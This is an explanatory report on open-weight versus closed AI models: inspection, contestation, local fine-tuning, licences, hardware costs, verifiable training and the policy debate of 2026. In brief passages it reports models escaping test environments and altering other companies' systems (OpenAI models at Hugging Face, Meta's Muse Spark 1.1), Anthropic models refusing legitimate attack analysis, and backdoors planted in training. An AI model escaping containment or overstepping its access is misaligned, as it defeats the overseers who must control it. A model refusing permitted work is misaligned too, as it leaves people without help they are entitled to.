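# Open-weight and closed AI models: public inspection, contestation and local fine-tuning

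## What open-weight and closed models let outsiders do

Developers offer AI models to other people in two main forms, open-weight and closed. The terms refer to a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its answers. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, usually without the training data or training code, and anyone who downloads them can run, study and change the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers the model through a service such as a chatbot. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on closed models. Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight.

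Whether a model is open-weight or closed affects how well people outside the developer can examine it, object to it and adapt it. For example, a city might use a language model to sort housing benefit applications into those to pay, those to return for more documents and those to pass to a fraud investigator.

*Inspection* means that someone other than the developer examines a model to learn what it does and why. An auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and check whether those with foreign-sounding names go to the investigator more often. *Contestation* means that people affected by a model challenge its output or behaviour in a way that can lead to an explanation, correction or redress. An applicant who has waited two months because of a wrong fraud flag might ask why the flag is there and demand its removal. *Fine-tuning* is further training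 of a finished model on new data, and it is local when the model's users do it for their own needs. The city, or a tenants' association that helps people apply, might train the model on past applications so that it handles local forms and the languages applicants write in.

Access to the model matters more for some of these uses than for others. Contesting a decision depends at least as much on the city's procedures, and a right of appeal would probably help an applicant more than access to the weights.

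### How a model turns text into probabilities

A language model repeats one calculation many times. Software cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up each one in a fixed vocabulary, often of 100,000 entries or more. Each token becomes a row of numbers, and the rows pass through dozens of layers of multiplication and addition. The weights are mostly the multipliers in these layers. Training sets their values by running the model on many examples. For large language models, the training text amounts to trillions of tokens, according to NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency.

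The last layer produces one score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose the city's text ends with "This application should be", and only three next tokens have scores high enough to matter: "paid" with 2, "returned" with 1 and "investigated" with 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The software then picks either the most likely token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

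None of this changes the model's weights. Only training does that, and fine-tuning is a form of training, so anyone who wants to fine-tune a model needs either its weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them.

### What an API passes on and holds back

An API (application programming interface) lets other people's software send requests to a hosted model and receive answers. The city's case-handling system would send an application with some instructions and get back the word "paid". The weights and the intermediate numbers stay on the host's machines. What else the API returns depends on the host. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025), a study of what people need before they can use a released system, notes that some APIs give access to the scores behind each token. Some also return the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The programmer Simon Willison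 saved this reasoning when he tried out a new Kimi model (*Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026).

Researchers use the term *black-box access* when a person can only send inputs and see outputs. *White-box access* means the person can read and alter the weights and internal computations. An API that returns scores falls between the two, but much closer to black-box access.

Suppose that changing the name in the auditor's test raises the score for "investigated" from 0 to 0.5. Its probability rises from 9% to 14%, but "paid" remains the most likely word. An auditor who can see the scores finds the shift with two requests. If the API returns only text and the host always picks the most likely token, the auditor reads "paid" both times and misses the shift. If the host samples tokens at random, the auditor needs more than 600 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the shift at the usual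 5% significance level.

An auditor who tests a model through an interface may also not know exactly what they are testing. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an interface can hide further layers between the user and the model, such as content filters, and that the host can change the underlying model without notice. The auditor may therefore find no problems only because a filter removed them, or may have tested a model that the city no longer uses. Running the interface also lets the host supervise use by identifying users, watching for misuse, limiting the number of requests and cutting people off.

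### Four levels of access

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists seven options for sharing a model, from giving outsiders no access to making everything public. Four levels of access matter most for inspection, contestation and adaptation.

At the first level of access, outsiders use the model through a chat window or an API. They can change the instructions they send and attach documents, but this doesn't change the model.

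At the second, the developer also sells fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains the model on them using its own machines, and the customer can then send requests to the altered model. The developer keeps the new weights and decides how long to offer the altered model. Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

At the third level, outsiders can download the weights, which fundamentally changes their relationship with the developer. NTIA names three consequences: outsiders can customise the model beyond anything the developer planned, they can run it on machines of their own choosing without sending data to the developer, and the developer can no longer control the model or see how it is used. A hosting site can take the file down, but people who already have it can pass it on. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7B through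 BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down. Outsiders can also make harmful changes, including removing the safeguards that stop a model from giving dangerous help.

At the fourth level, that of fully open models, the developer also releases the training data, training code and documentation. Outsiders can then study where a behaviour came from as well as the behaviour itself.

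| Level | A regulator can | A member of the public can | A community organisation can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat or API only | Send test cases and compare the answers; ask the developer for the rest, or use legal powers to get it | Use the service, keep copies of bad answers, complain | Run batches of test cases within the terms of service; adapt the model only through instructions and attached documents |
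| Fine-tuning through the developer's service | Also test how the model behaves after training on chosen data | Do little more than before | Train on local forms or a local language, by handing the data to the developer and accepting its rules |
| Downloadable weights | Keep a fixed copy, repeat a test exactly, read the internal computations, alter them and watch the effect | Run small models at home; read what independent researchers find in large ones | Fine-tune on its own or rented machines, keep data in-house and keep a version for as long as it likes |
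| Fully open | Also search the training data for the source of a fault, and retrain to test an explanation | Look for their own writing or personal details in the training data, if someone builds a search tool | Check how well the data covers its language or members, and rebuild with better data if it can pay |

These levels describe the access everyone gets, but a developer may give selected people more. It can share weights only with vetted researchers, or give auditors full access to a model before release. A model can also move between levels. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 4 November, which it did. The model was a closed model for outsiders during those twelve days.

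### Why "open-weight" is not "open source"

Open source software comes with its source code, so a programmer can read how each part works and change it. A file of weights contains billions of numbers and no record of the texts used to train the model. If a city auditor finds that a model flags applicants from one district too often, the weights may help the auditor measure the tendency and even trace it inside the model. But the auditor can't tell from the weights whether the tendency came from crime reports in the training data or from examples the developer added later.

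The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the accepted definition of open source software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires code and information about the training data along with the weights. The OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) argues that without these, users inherit the developer's decisions as defaults and may be unable to audit, adapt or secure the model fully. Very few prominent models meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the required information about training data. According to the OSI, the G7 governments agreed in 2026 on a shared vocabulary for AI openness that includes a stricter category, "Open Source AI with Open Data", limited to systems whose full training data is also free to use.

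A developer's legal duties can depend on whether its model counts as open source. *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer et al., 2025) compares several official texts. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some disclosure and documentation requirements, unless the developer makes money from them. Under Singapore's framework, an open-source model is expected to come with everything needed to retrain it from scratch. A US bill suggests a possible exemption for open-source models but doesn't define them. In the paper's mathematical model, a developer chooses a degree of openness between 0 and 1 and pays a compliance cost if it falls below the regulator's threshold. If the threshold is low, the developer can qualify for the exemption by publishing only the weights, even though the public learns nothing about the data.

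Licences are a separate matter, since they govern what people may do with the files they have. The MIT and Apache 2.0 licences, both common in open source software, allow nearly any use. Half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's data carry a licence that OSI has approved, which still does not make them open source AI, because a licence cannot supply missing data. Other developers write their own terms:

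- Meta's licence for Llama 4 requires a separate grant for companies with more than 700 million monthly users, and makes anyone who distributes a derived model begin its name with "Llama", according to *The Open-Weight AI War* (2026).
- Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires businesses that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement once their revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the company credit for calling the model "open weight" and never "open source".
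- Amazon released its Ergo model in December 2026 under a licence of its own, as TrustList's *Ergo* records.

The first two would barely affect a city or a tenants' association, but they matter more to the hosting companies that might rent them a model. Some licences also forbid particular uses or set ethical conditions, and NTIA warns that such terms can be hard to enforce.

### The right to download and the ability to run

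A computer running a model has to hold the model's weights in fast memory. The space they take is the number of parameters (for this purpose, weights) times the bytes each one occupies, so eight billion parameters at two bytes each need about 16 gigabytes (GB), and a trillion at one byte each need about 1,000 GB. Developers and users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, at some risk to quality.

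| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Size of the weights | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small model | 8 billion | 2 | 16 GB | Arithmetic |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 1 | 405 GB | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 2 | 810 GB | Solaiman and colleagues |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | just over 0.5 | 626 GB | TrustList |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2 | 2,220 GB | TrustList |
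| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | just over 0.5 | 1,560 GB | Willison |

Solaiman and colleagues use the rule of thumb that running a model takes about 20% more memory than its weights alone. The small model then needs about 19 GB, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Llama 3.1 405B needs at least eight of Nvidia's 80 GB H100 chips at one byte per parameter, and twelve at two bytes per parameter with the longest permitted input. At the early-2025 price of about $25,000 a chip, that costs $200,000 to $300,000, excluding servers and electricity. By the 20% rule, Kimi K3 needs 24 chips, which would cost $600,000. Training takes more memory than running a model. Full fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B takes 3,250 GB, though other methods need less.

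Many large models now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network processes each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This design greatly reduces computation but saves much less memory, because the next token may use a different part of the network and the machine has to keep every part readily available.

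A community organisation can own a small model outright but can usually only rent a large one. Small models are weaker. Mozilla reports that the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top on a widely used index of ability, and the best that runs on a single chip scored 23 points below. In a developer survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, infrastructure or computing costs were the most commonly named challenge, at 27%, but Mozilla attributes the lower rate at which open models reach everyday use to poor tooling.

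People who rent an open-weight model from a hosting company use it through an API, as they would a closed model. Willison counted seven companies offering Kimi K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter on the day Moonshot released the weights, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Users may not notice that they are renting. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, lists Kimi K3 alongside other models, but iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here* explains that it runs on Ollama's servers.

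If the city rents Kimi K3 in this way, its staff send and receive text, much as they would with a closed model. The host can run a compressed copy, add a filter or switch to a newer version. The applicant wrongly flagged for fraud is no better off than with a closed model. Open weights still let the city move the same model to another host, or to its own machines if it can afford them. They also let an independent laboratory download and test the model, though its findings apply to the city's system only if the host runs the published weights unaltered, and they don't cover any instructions or filters that the host or the city has added.

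### Who publishes weights at the end of 2026

The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 Kimi K3.1 Pro led all open-weight models and was about three months behind the best closed model on public sale. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was the strongest American open-weight model. At launch, Amazon (2026) compared it with seven others, including GLM 5.3 from China's Z.ai, Mistral Large 4 from France and Nemotron 3 Ultra from the American chip maker Nvidia. OpenAI and Google are best known for their closed models, but they also publish the weights of smaller ones.

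Chinese models also lead in use, at least where it can be measured. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. OpenRouter forwards requests to hosting companies, so all of those users were using the models through an API. UC Today reported that Alibaba's Qwen family overtook Llama in February 2026 as the most downloaded on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, with 942 million downloads to Llama's 476 million.

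Fully open models are rarer and tend to come from public bodies and non-profit groups. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

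## The case for open weights, and for opening more than weights

Supporters of open models agree that an API gives outsiders too little access, but they disagree about how much a developer should publish. Some think public weights already give outsiders a strong check on developers. Others think weights alone are a poor check because they leave out the training data, the choices behind the training and the finished system that people deal with.

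### Public weights as a check on developers

The argument for public weights runs roughly as follows:

1. The developer of a closed model decides what outsiders can learn about it, so they have to take much of what it reports on trust.
2. Anyone who holds the weights can test the developer's claims without asking permission.
3. A developer can't withdraw or secretly change a copy on someone else's machine.
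4. When many organisations can run and improve strong models, no single company controls the technology.
5. Public weights therefore help to hold developers to account, and governments should have good evidence of harm before restricting them.

Much of this appears in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, when some in US policy circles wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models. According to the letter, closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Open weights let many more people look for weaknesses and build safeguards. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They reply that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use,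 and that protections should be based on demonstrated harms, not on the assumption that closed systems are safer.

The letter asks policymakers to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. It also asks them to leave room for distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). It does not commit its signatories to releasing models, publishing their training data or responding to what outsiders find. The control it describes belongs mostly to customers. A city that used an open model to sort benefit applications would depend less on one supplier, but the letter proposes nothing for an applicant whom the model wrongly flags for fraud.

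Twenty-five companies and groups signed at first, among them Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not. Constantin (2026) observed in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* that these three would gain most from a crackdown on open models. By 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google, which made that reading harder to sustain. Anthropic still did not sign and published its own position, denying that it had ever advocated a ban (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

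Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weight models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Together AI and Fireworks AI charge for hosting models that other companies trained. Firms that build products on models, such as the coding company Replit, gain from cheaper ones. Replit's president, Michele Catasta, told Fortune (2026) that a ban would set an awful precedent. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they may explain why more of the letter is about competition and cost than about inspection.

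Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary from a Washington think tank, gives an example of the problem with needing a developer's permission. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's closed models, they refused much of the work because their safeguards did not distinguish studying an attack from launching one. The company made progress after switching to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai that Nvidia had compressed. Although Hugging Face was using the models as tools rather than inspecting them, similar refusals could stop an auditor whose test cases look like misuse. The commentary goes too far when it claims that only a closed model's developer examines its inner workings, since some developers give deeper access to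 outsiders they choose.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list of benefits. Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote it with Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models and so has an interest in their reputation. According to Tse and colleagues, open weights let researchers, regulators and civil society compare a developer's claims with the model's behaviour. They also let testers attack a model with the tools real attackers would use. Tse and colleagues add two qualifications that the July letter lacks. The benefits depend on how much the developer shares besides the weights, and they don't settle whether it should release any particular model.

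In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) gives a recent example of secret changes. Researchers criticised Anthropic for altering how a model behaved without telling users, and Anthropic reversed course. Konwinski, who co-founded two of the letter's signatories, Databricks and Perplexity, objects less to the decision than to the company's assumption that it was entitled to make it. A city with a downloaded copy can indefinitely keep the version its auditor tested. The shutdown of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 gave supporters another reason to value this. The drawback is that a developer can't withdraw a dangerous model once others have downloaded it.

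### The argument from concentrated power

Some supporters care less about testing individual models than about who controls the technology. Brookings warns that if a few closed providers dominate AI, they may capture their regulators and obtain rules that keep newcomers out. Three providers account for about 88% of US companies' production use of AI through APIs, according to the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026). Its author works for Reflection, a start-up that builds open-weight models. The figure also leaves out companies that run models on their own machines, so it overstates the providers' share of all AI use.

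Elizabeth Seger, who works on AI policy at the British think tank Demos, discussed this worry with Carnegie Council in 2024. Her interviewer feared that a small AI oligopoly would hold power for the next hundred years, but he was also uncomfortable with letting anyone use open models for harmful purposes. Seger replied that "AI" covers far too many kinds of technology. If she is right, the argument from concentrated power can't settle whether all models should be open. It might justify releasing a translation model, which few people could use to do much harm, but not a model that could help someone design a pathogen.

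Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* extends the argument from companies to governments, and presents open-weight models as the only thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That seems exaggerated, since activists fought it for a long time without them. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that an activist who runs a model at home leaves no chat records that a government could force a company to hand over.

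The main objection is that weights are only one source of power over AI. Meredith Whittaker, who heads the messaging service Signal, grants in the AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026) that people can usefully examine and adjust an open-weight model. But she traces the concentration of power to data, computing systems, distribution networks and established reach, and publishing weights changes none of these. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) likewise points to unequal access to computing power, data and expertise among the users of open models. Tse and colleagues unintentionally lend the objection some support. They expect misuse of the largest open-weight models to come mostly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning these models takes so much equipment and skill. The same requirements would hinder a tenants' association that wanted to examine one.

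Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) describes how large technology companies benefited from the internet's open standards and then built a closed layer on top of them. Something similar could happen with AI if everyone can download the best models but only a few companies can afford to host them.

### What the weights leave out

Critics have complained about loose uses of the word "open" for years. In *Open (For Business)*, Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) found that developers often used it as an aspiration or as marketing. In 2024 Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse of Radboud University brought the term *open-washing* into the debate about EU regulation. It describes companies that take credit for openness while withholding what outsiders need to scrutinise them. They rated more than 45 text and image generators on fourteen aspects of openness, from training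 data to licences, and concluded that many were open-weight at best. Their work led to the European Open Source AI Index, which also rates the parts of a release separately. The problem persists, judging by Mozilla's survey of open releases.

Critics argue that to hold a developer responsible for a fault, outsiders need to know where the fault came from and whether the developer could have avoided it. The weights don't record the data or decisions behind the training, and they don't include the instructions, filters and staff that surround a model in use. Outsiders who have only the weights may therefore find that something is wrong without learning why or who is responsible.

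*Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) develops this by comparison with open source software. Programmers who find a flaw in such software can usually trace it to particular lines of code. They can then propose a correction to the project, known as a pull request. If the maintainers refuse it, the programmers can copy the code and develop it separately, which is called a fork.

Nobel and colleagues argue that outsiders who want to correct an open-weight model can't easily do so, either through its developer or by changing it themselves. Without the training data, they can't confidently predict what a change to the weights will do, so the developer has little reason to accept their corrections. They can fine-tune the model themselves, but they can't retrain it from scratch on better data, and they have to redo their changes whenever the developer releases a new version. Nobel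 and colleagues compare working from the weights alone to working out a recipe from a finished cake. One of their examples is the overuse of the word "delve", which may come from formal Nigerian English in the training text. Outsiders can measure how often a model uses the word, but they can only guess why without seeing that text.

One of the three, Chinmayi Sharma, sits on Microsoft's Responsible AI Committee, according to the author note in the 2025 draft, *Unbundling AI Openness*. Microsoft led the July letter, so this tie, if it matters at all, would bias her against the argument she makes. The published article, *Untangling AI Openness* by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026), replaces "open source AI" with "open spectrum AI" to reflect that systems can be open to different degrees.

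Outsiders can probably do more than the comparison suggests. They can use distillation to train a new model on an old one's answers, even if the new model has a different internal design. But the new model may pick up the old one's faults, and nobody outside the original developer will know where those faults came from.

Publishing training data also has drawbacks. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) describes a dispute between people who regard training data as the equivalent of source code and people who point to privacy, licensing and consent. Both sides have a point in the city's case. If the city fine-tunes a model on past benefit applications, an auditor would learn a great deal from those files, but they contain the incomes and illnesses of the applicants the audit is supposed to protect. The city could show the files to an auditor bound by confidentiality, which would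 give the auditor what they need without making the model fully open.

### Fully open models as public infrastructure

If companies have little reason to publish their data, governments could fund models whose developers publish theirs. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments should fund infrastructure and institutions that keep open models accessible and govern them in the public interest. Its reason is that a volunteer can maintain ordinary software on a laptop, but training and running a large model takes data and computing power that only a few organisations can provide. Open licences alone therefore leave most people dependent on those organisations. Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, makes a similar case for "public AI" under democratic governance.

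Apertus, the Swiss national model, is the clearest example of a fully open model from public institutions. The American non-profit Ai2 releases its OLMo models in much the same way. A researcher who suspects that a fault in one of these models comes from its training data can search that data, or retrain the model without the suspect texts. The drawback is their size. The ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models, describes OLMo as fully open but mostly small.

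Some critics also want the public to govern AI models. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, objects that an open-weight release gives the public access to a corporate product but no power to govern it. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sets a similar standard, under which a model fully belongs to the public only if people collectively govern its data, computing power and documentation. A government could publish every file without consulting anyone about what the model should do. Public funding also replaces dependence on a company with dependence on a state, though people who have the files can keep working with the model if the state loses interest.

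### OPEN-1B and the auditable training run

Even a fully open release requires some trust, because a developer might publish a dataset and secretly train on other data as well. Repeating the training and comparing the weights wouldn't expose this, since the weights won't match even if the developer was honest.

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101. Different chips add in different orders, and over billions of additions the small discrepancies produce different weights, so an auditor can't tell the effects of rounding from the effects of tampering.

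Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, removed these discrepancies. They work for Gensyn, a company that develops software for distributed machine learning and would benefit if customers demanded verified training. Their software library, RepOps, makes every type of chip it supports add in the same order and round in the same way. It also produces the same random numbers on every machine by calculating each one from a starting value and its position in the sequence. The training text also stays in the same order, however many machines share the work. A laptop and a data centre chip therefore get results that are identical down to the last bit.

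Gensyn used this method to train a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens. Training took 80,957 steps, each of which adjusted the weights slightly. The company published the data, the code, a copy of the model from every hundredth step, and a *hash* for each step. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file changes. An audit then goes like this:

1. The auditor downloads a saved copy of the model from just before the step in question, or replays the run from the nearest earlier copy.
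2. The audit software works out which pieces of text the model should have seen next, and in which order.
3. The auditor's machine does, one after another, the calculations that 48 chips originally did in parallel, and updates the weights.
4. The auditor compares the hash of the result with the published one. If they differ, the step did not happen as Gensyn declared.

No individual could check the whole run. At the speed that Donaghy and colleagues measured, a single H100 chip would need about 15 minutes to check a typical step and nearly two and a half years to check them all, so they want many volunteers to check different steps. If Gensyn had slipped hidden text into 100 of the steps, 1,000 checks of randomly chosen steps would have a 71% chance of catching it, but the chance would fall to about 1% if it had tampered with only one step. A few training examples can be enough to plant a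 backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, so the volunteers would have to check practically every step to rule one out.

Even a complete audit proves only that the model came from the declared data and recipe. Donaghy and colleagues write that an auditor could be certain which biases may be present, but the dataset contains 332 million documents, and knowing what went into a model is not enough to know what it learned. The audit covers only the initial training, so an auditor would have to separately check any fine-tuning or instructions the city added. Auditors also have to rely on RepOps, Gensyn's proprietary software, unless someone writes an independent version.

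The method is also slow. On the same six machines, ordinary software trained about five times as fast, and nearly seven times as fast once the time for computing hashes is included. Partly for this reason, Gensyn trained OPEN-1B on a tenth of the text that Ai2 used for OLMo 2 1B, a model of similar size. OPEN-1B averaged 25.4 on a set of standard tests, against 31.9 for OLMo. On one of them, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question, OPEN-1B scored 25.9% and OLMo 26.9%, both close to the 25% expected from guessing. OPEN-1B isn't good enough for the city to sensibly use it to sort applications, but it shows that a developer can make its account of a training run checkable.

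### The facts in dispute

The case for public weights depends on several claims that evidence could overturn:

- Inspectors find important faults with the weights that they would miss through an API.
- Enough independent people have the money, skill and motivation to look, and someone acts on what they find.
- Releases spread control over AI to more people, and don't simply move it from developers to chip makers and hosting companies.
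- The harm from models that nobody can recall or correct everywhere is smaller than the benefit of the check.

The critics' argument depends on serious faults often coming from data or training choices that the weights don't reveal. If researchers learn to trace such faults from the weights alone, the missing data will matter less. The case for public models also depends on governments continuing to pay for models good enough for people to choose over commercial ones. Audits like Gensyn's will matter outside research only if the method works at an affordable cost on models more than a thousand times larger.

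## The case for closed models under supervision, and for graded release

Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back. Some people conclude that the most capable models should stay with a host who can watch what users do with them and stop misuse. Others argue that developers rarely have to choose between publishing everything and nothing. They favour *graded release*, in which a developer opens a model in stages or to selected groups, depending on the risk.

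### A host that can watch and stop a model

The case for keeping capable models closed starts from the powers that a developer gives up by publishing weights:

1. Some models could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, or could act against their developers' intentions.
2. The host of a closed model can see requests, refuse dangerous ones, cut off users, and correct or withdraw the model for everyone at once.
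3. People who download a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither see this nor undo it.
4. Regulators can supervise a few hosts more easily than everyone who holds a copy.
5. A model with dangerous capabilities should therefore stay with a supervised host, at least until tests show that publishing it is safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers who publish weights can no longer revoke access, update safeguards or prevent misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). Nobel and colleagues, who don't want all models closed, accept that regulators can oversee a few firms more easily than many. But they share the concern about single points of failure raised in the July open letter.

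A host can also choose who gets a new capability first. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, argues that defenders need a better model than attackers have, and need it earlier. Publishing the weights gives defenders, at best, the same model at the same time as attackers, who can then do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching their software.

However, Tse and colleagues point out that hosts see little of what customers do with a model, and that customers can sometimes override safeguards through a hosted fine-tuning service. The host of the city's model might process thousands of benefit applications without learning that a mistaken fraud flag had cost someone two months of payments.

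### Amodei's position

Amodei asks for fewer restrictions than his critics often suggest. In *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, he writes that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also opposes barring US companies from using Chinese open-weight models, a measure that some US officials were reportedly considering. He thinks such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses.

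He worries most that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and use them for war or repression. This danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights. He also worries that people will misuse powerful models, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Here he thinks open-weight models may carry more risk than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor them or apply safeguards, and can't withdraw them.

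Amodei supports three measures:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese developers build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

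Amodei wants the tests to settle whether open-weight models are more dangerous and whether developers can reduce the danger. He mentions research on training a model in modules, some of which a developer could leave out of a public release. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have shown this only at small scale. Amodei also concedes that testing would work only if it were global, including China.

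He agrees with much of the July open letter, including its claims about access, competition and customers' control. But he doubts that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even with a crash programme like the one for Covid vaccines.

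Someone can oppose a ban on open-weight models as a category and still support blocking particular ones. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic proposed giving the US government legal authority to block models that pose catastrophic risks. Amodei wants a federal agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration to hold this power from its first day.

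Even under identical rules, testing would probably keep more open-weight models than closed ones off the market. A closed model can pass with its filters and monitoring in place, while an open-weight model has to be safe even after an attacker has modified it. For this reason, Tse and colleagues would treat open-weight models as dangerous at a lower level of capability.

Under the plan in Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), developers would publish a summary of their test results, an account of each new model, and a risk report at least every six months. The public could read these documents but couldn't fully check them without deeper access to the model. The plan concentrates on biological weapons, major cyberattacks, uncontrolled AI behaviour and dangerous automated research, so a developer could comply with all of it even if its model wrongly flagged benefit applicants for fraud.

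### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models, so rules that burden open-weight developers could help its business. Critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which large companies obtain safety rules that smaller competitors can't meet.

Masnick (2026), writing for the technology news site Techdirt, makes the charge in more detail in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. He argues that tests would catch dangerous capabilities however a developer obtained them, so a crackdown on distillation adds nothing to safety and only hurts cheaper competitors. He also expects mandatory testing to become a formality that only the largest companies can afford.

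The argument about distillation leaves out part of Amodei's reasoning. He supports the crackdown mainly to slow authoritarian governments, and testing models before release wouldn't stop a government from training and using one in secret. Still, Anthropic has an obvious interest in the crackdown. The White House has accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, and The Next Web observes that no other company in the dispute can claim such direct commercial harm, though it adds that this doesn't make the safety case wrong.

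Amodei rejects the charge, writing of the proposed ban on Chinese models that protecting US AI companies from competition "has never been my goal". The mandatory tests he wants would apply to Claude too, and he welcomes industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. The exemption would help small developers only until their models caught up. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complex certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

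Masnick also compares models with open source software, where publishing the code has often led people to fix flaws sooner. The comparison works less well for deliberate misuse. People have a good reason to fix a flaw in their web browser because it endangers them, but someone who uses a model to plan an attack has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

### Barring models that fail a review

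In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) objects that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open-weight models. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory reviews and a ban on any model that fails.

One of MacCarthy's examples is Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that a model should not be exempt from testing just because its developer plans to publish its weights.

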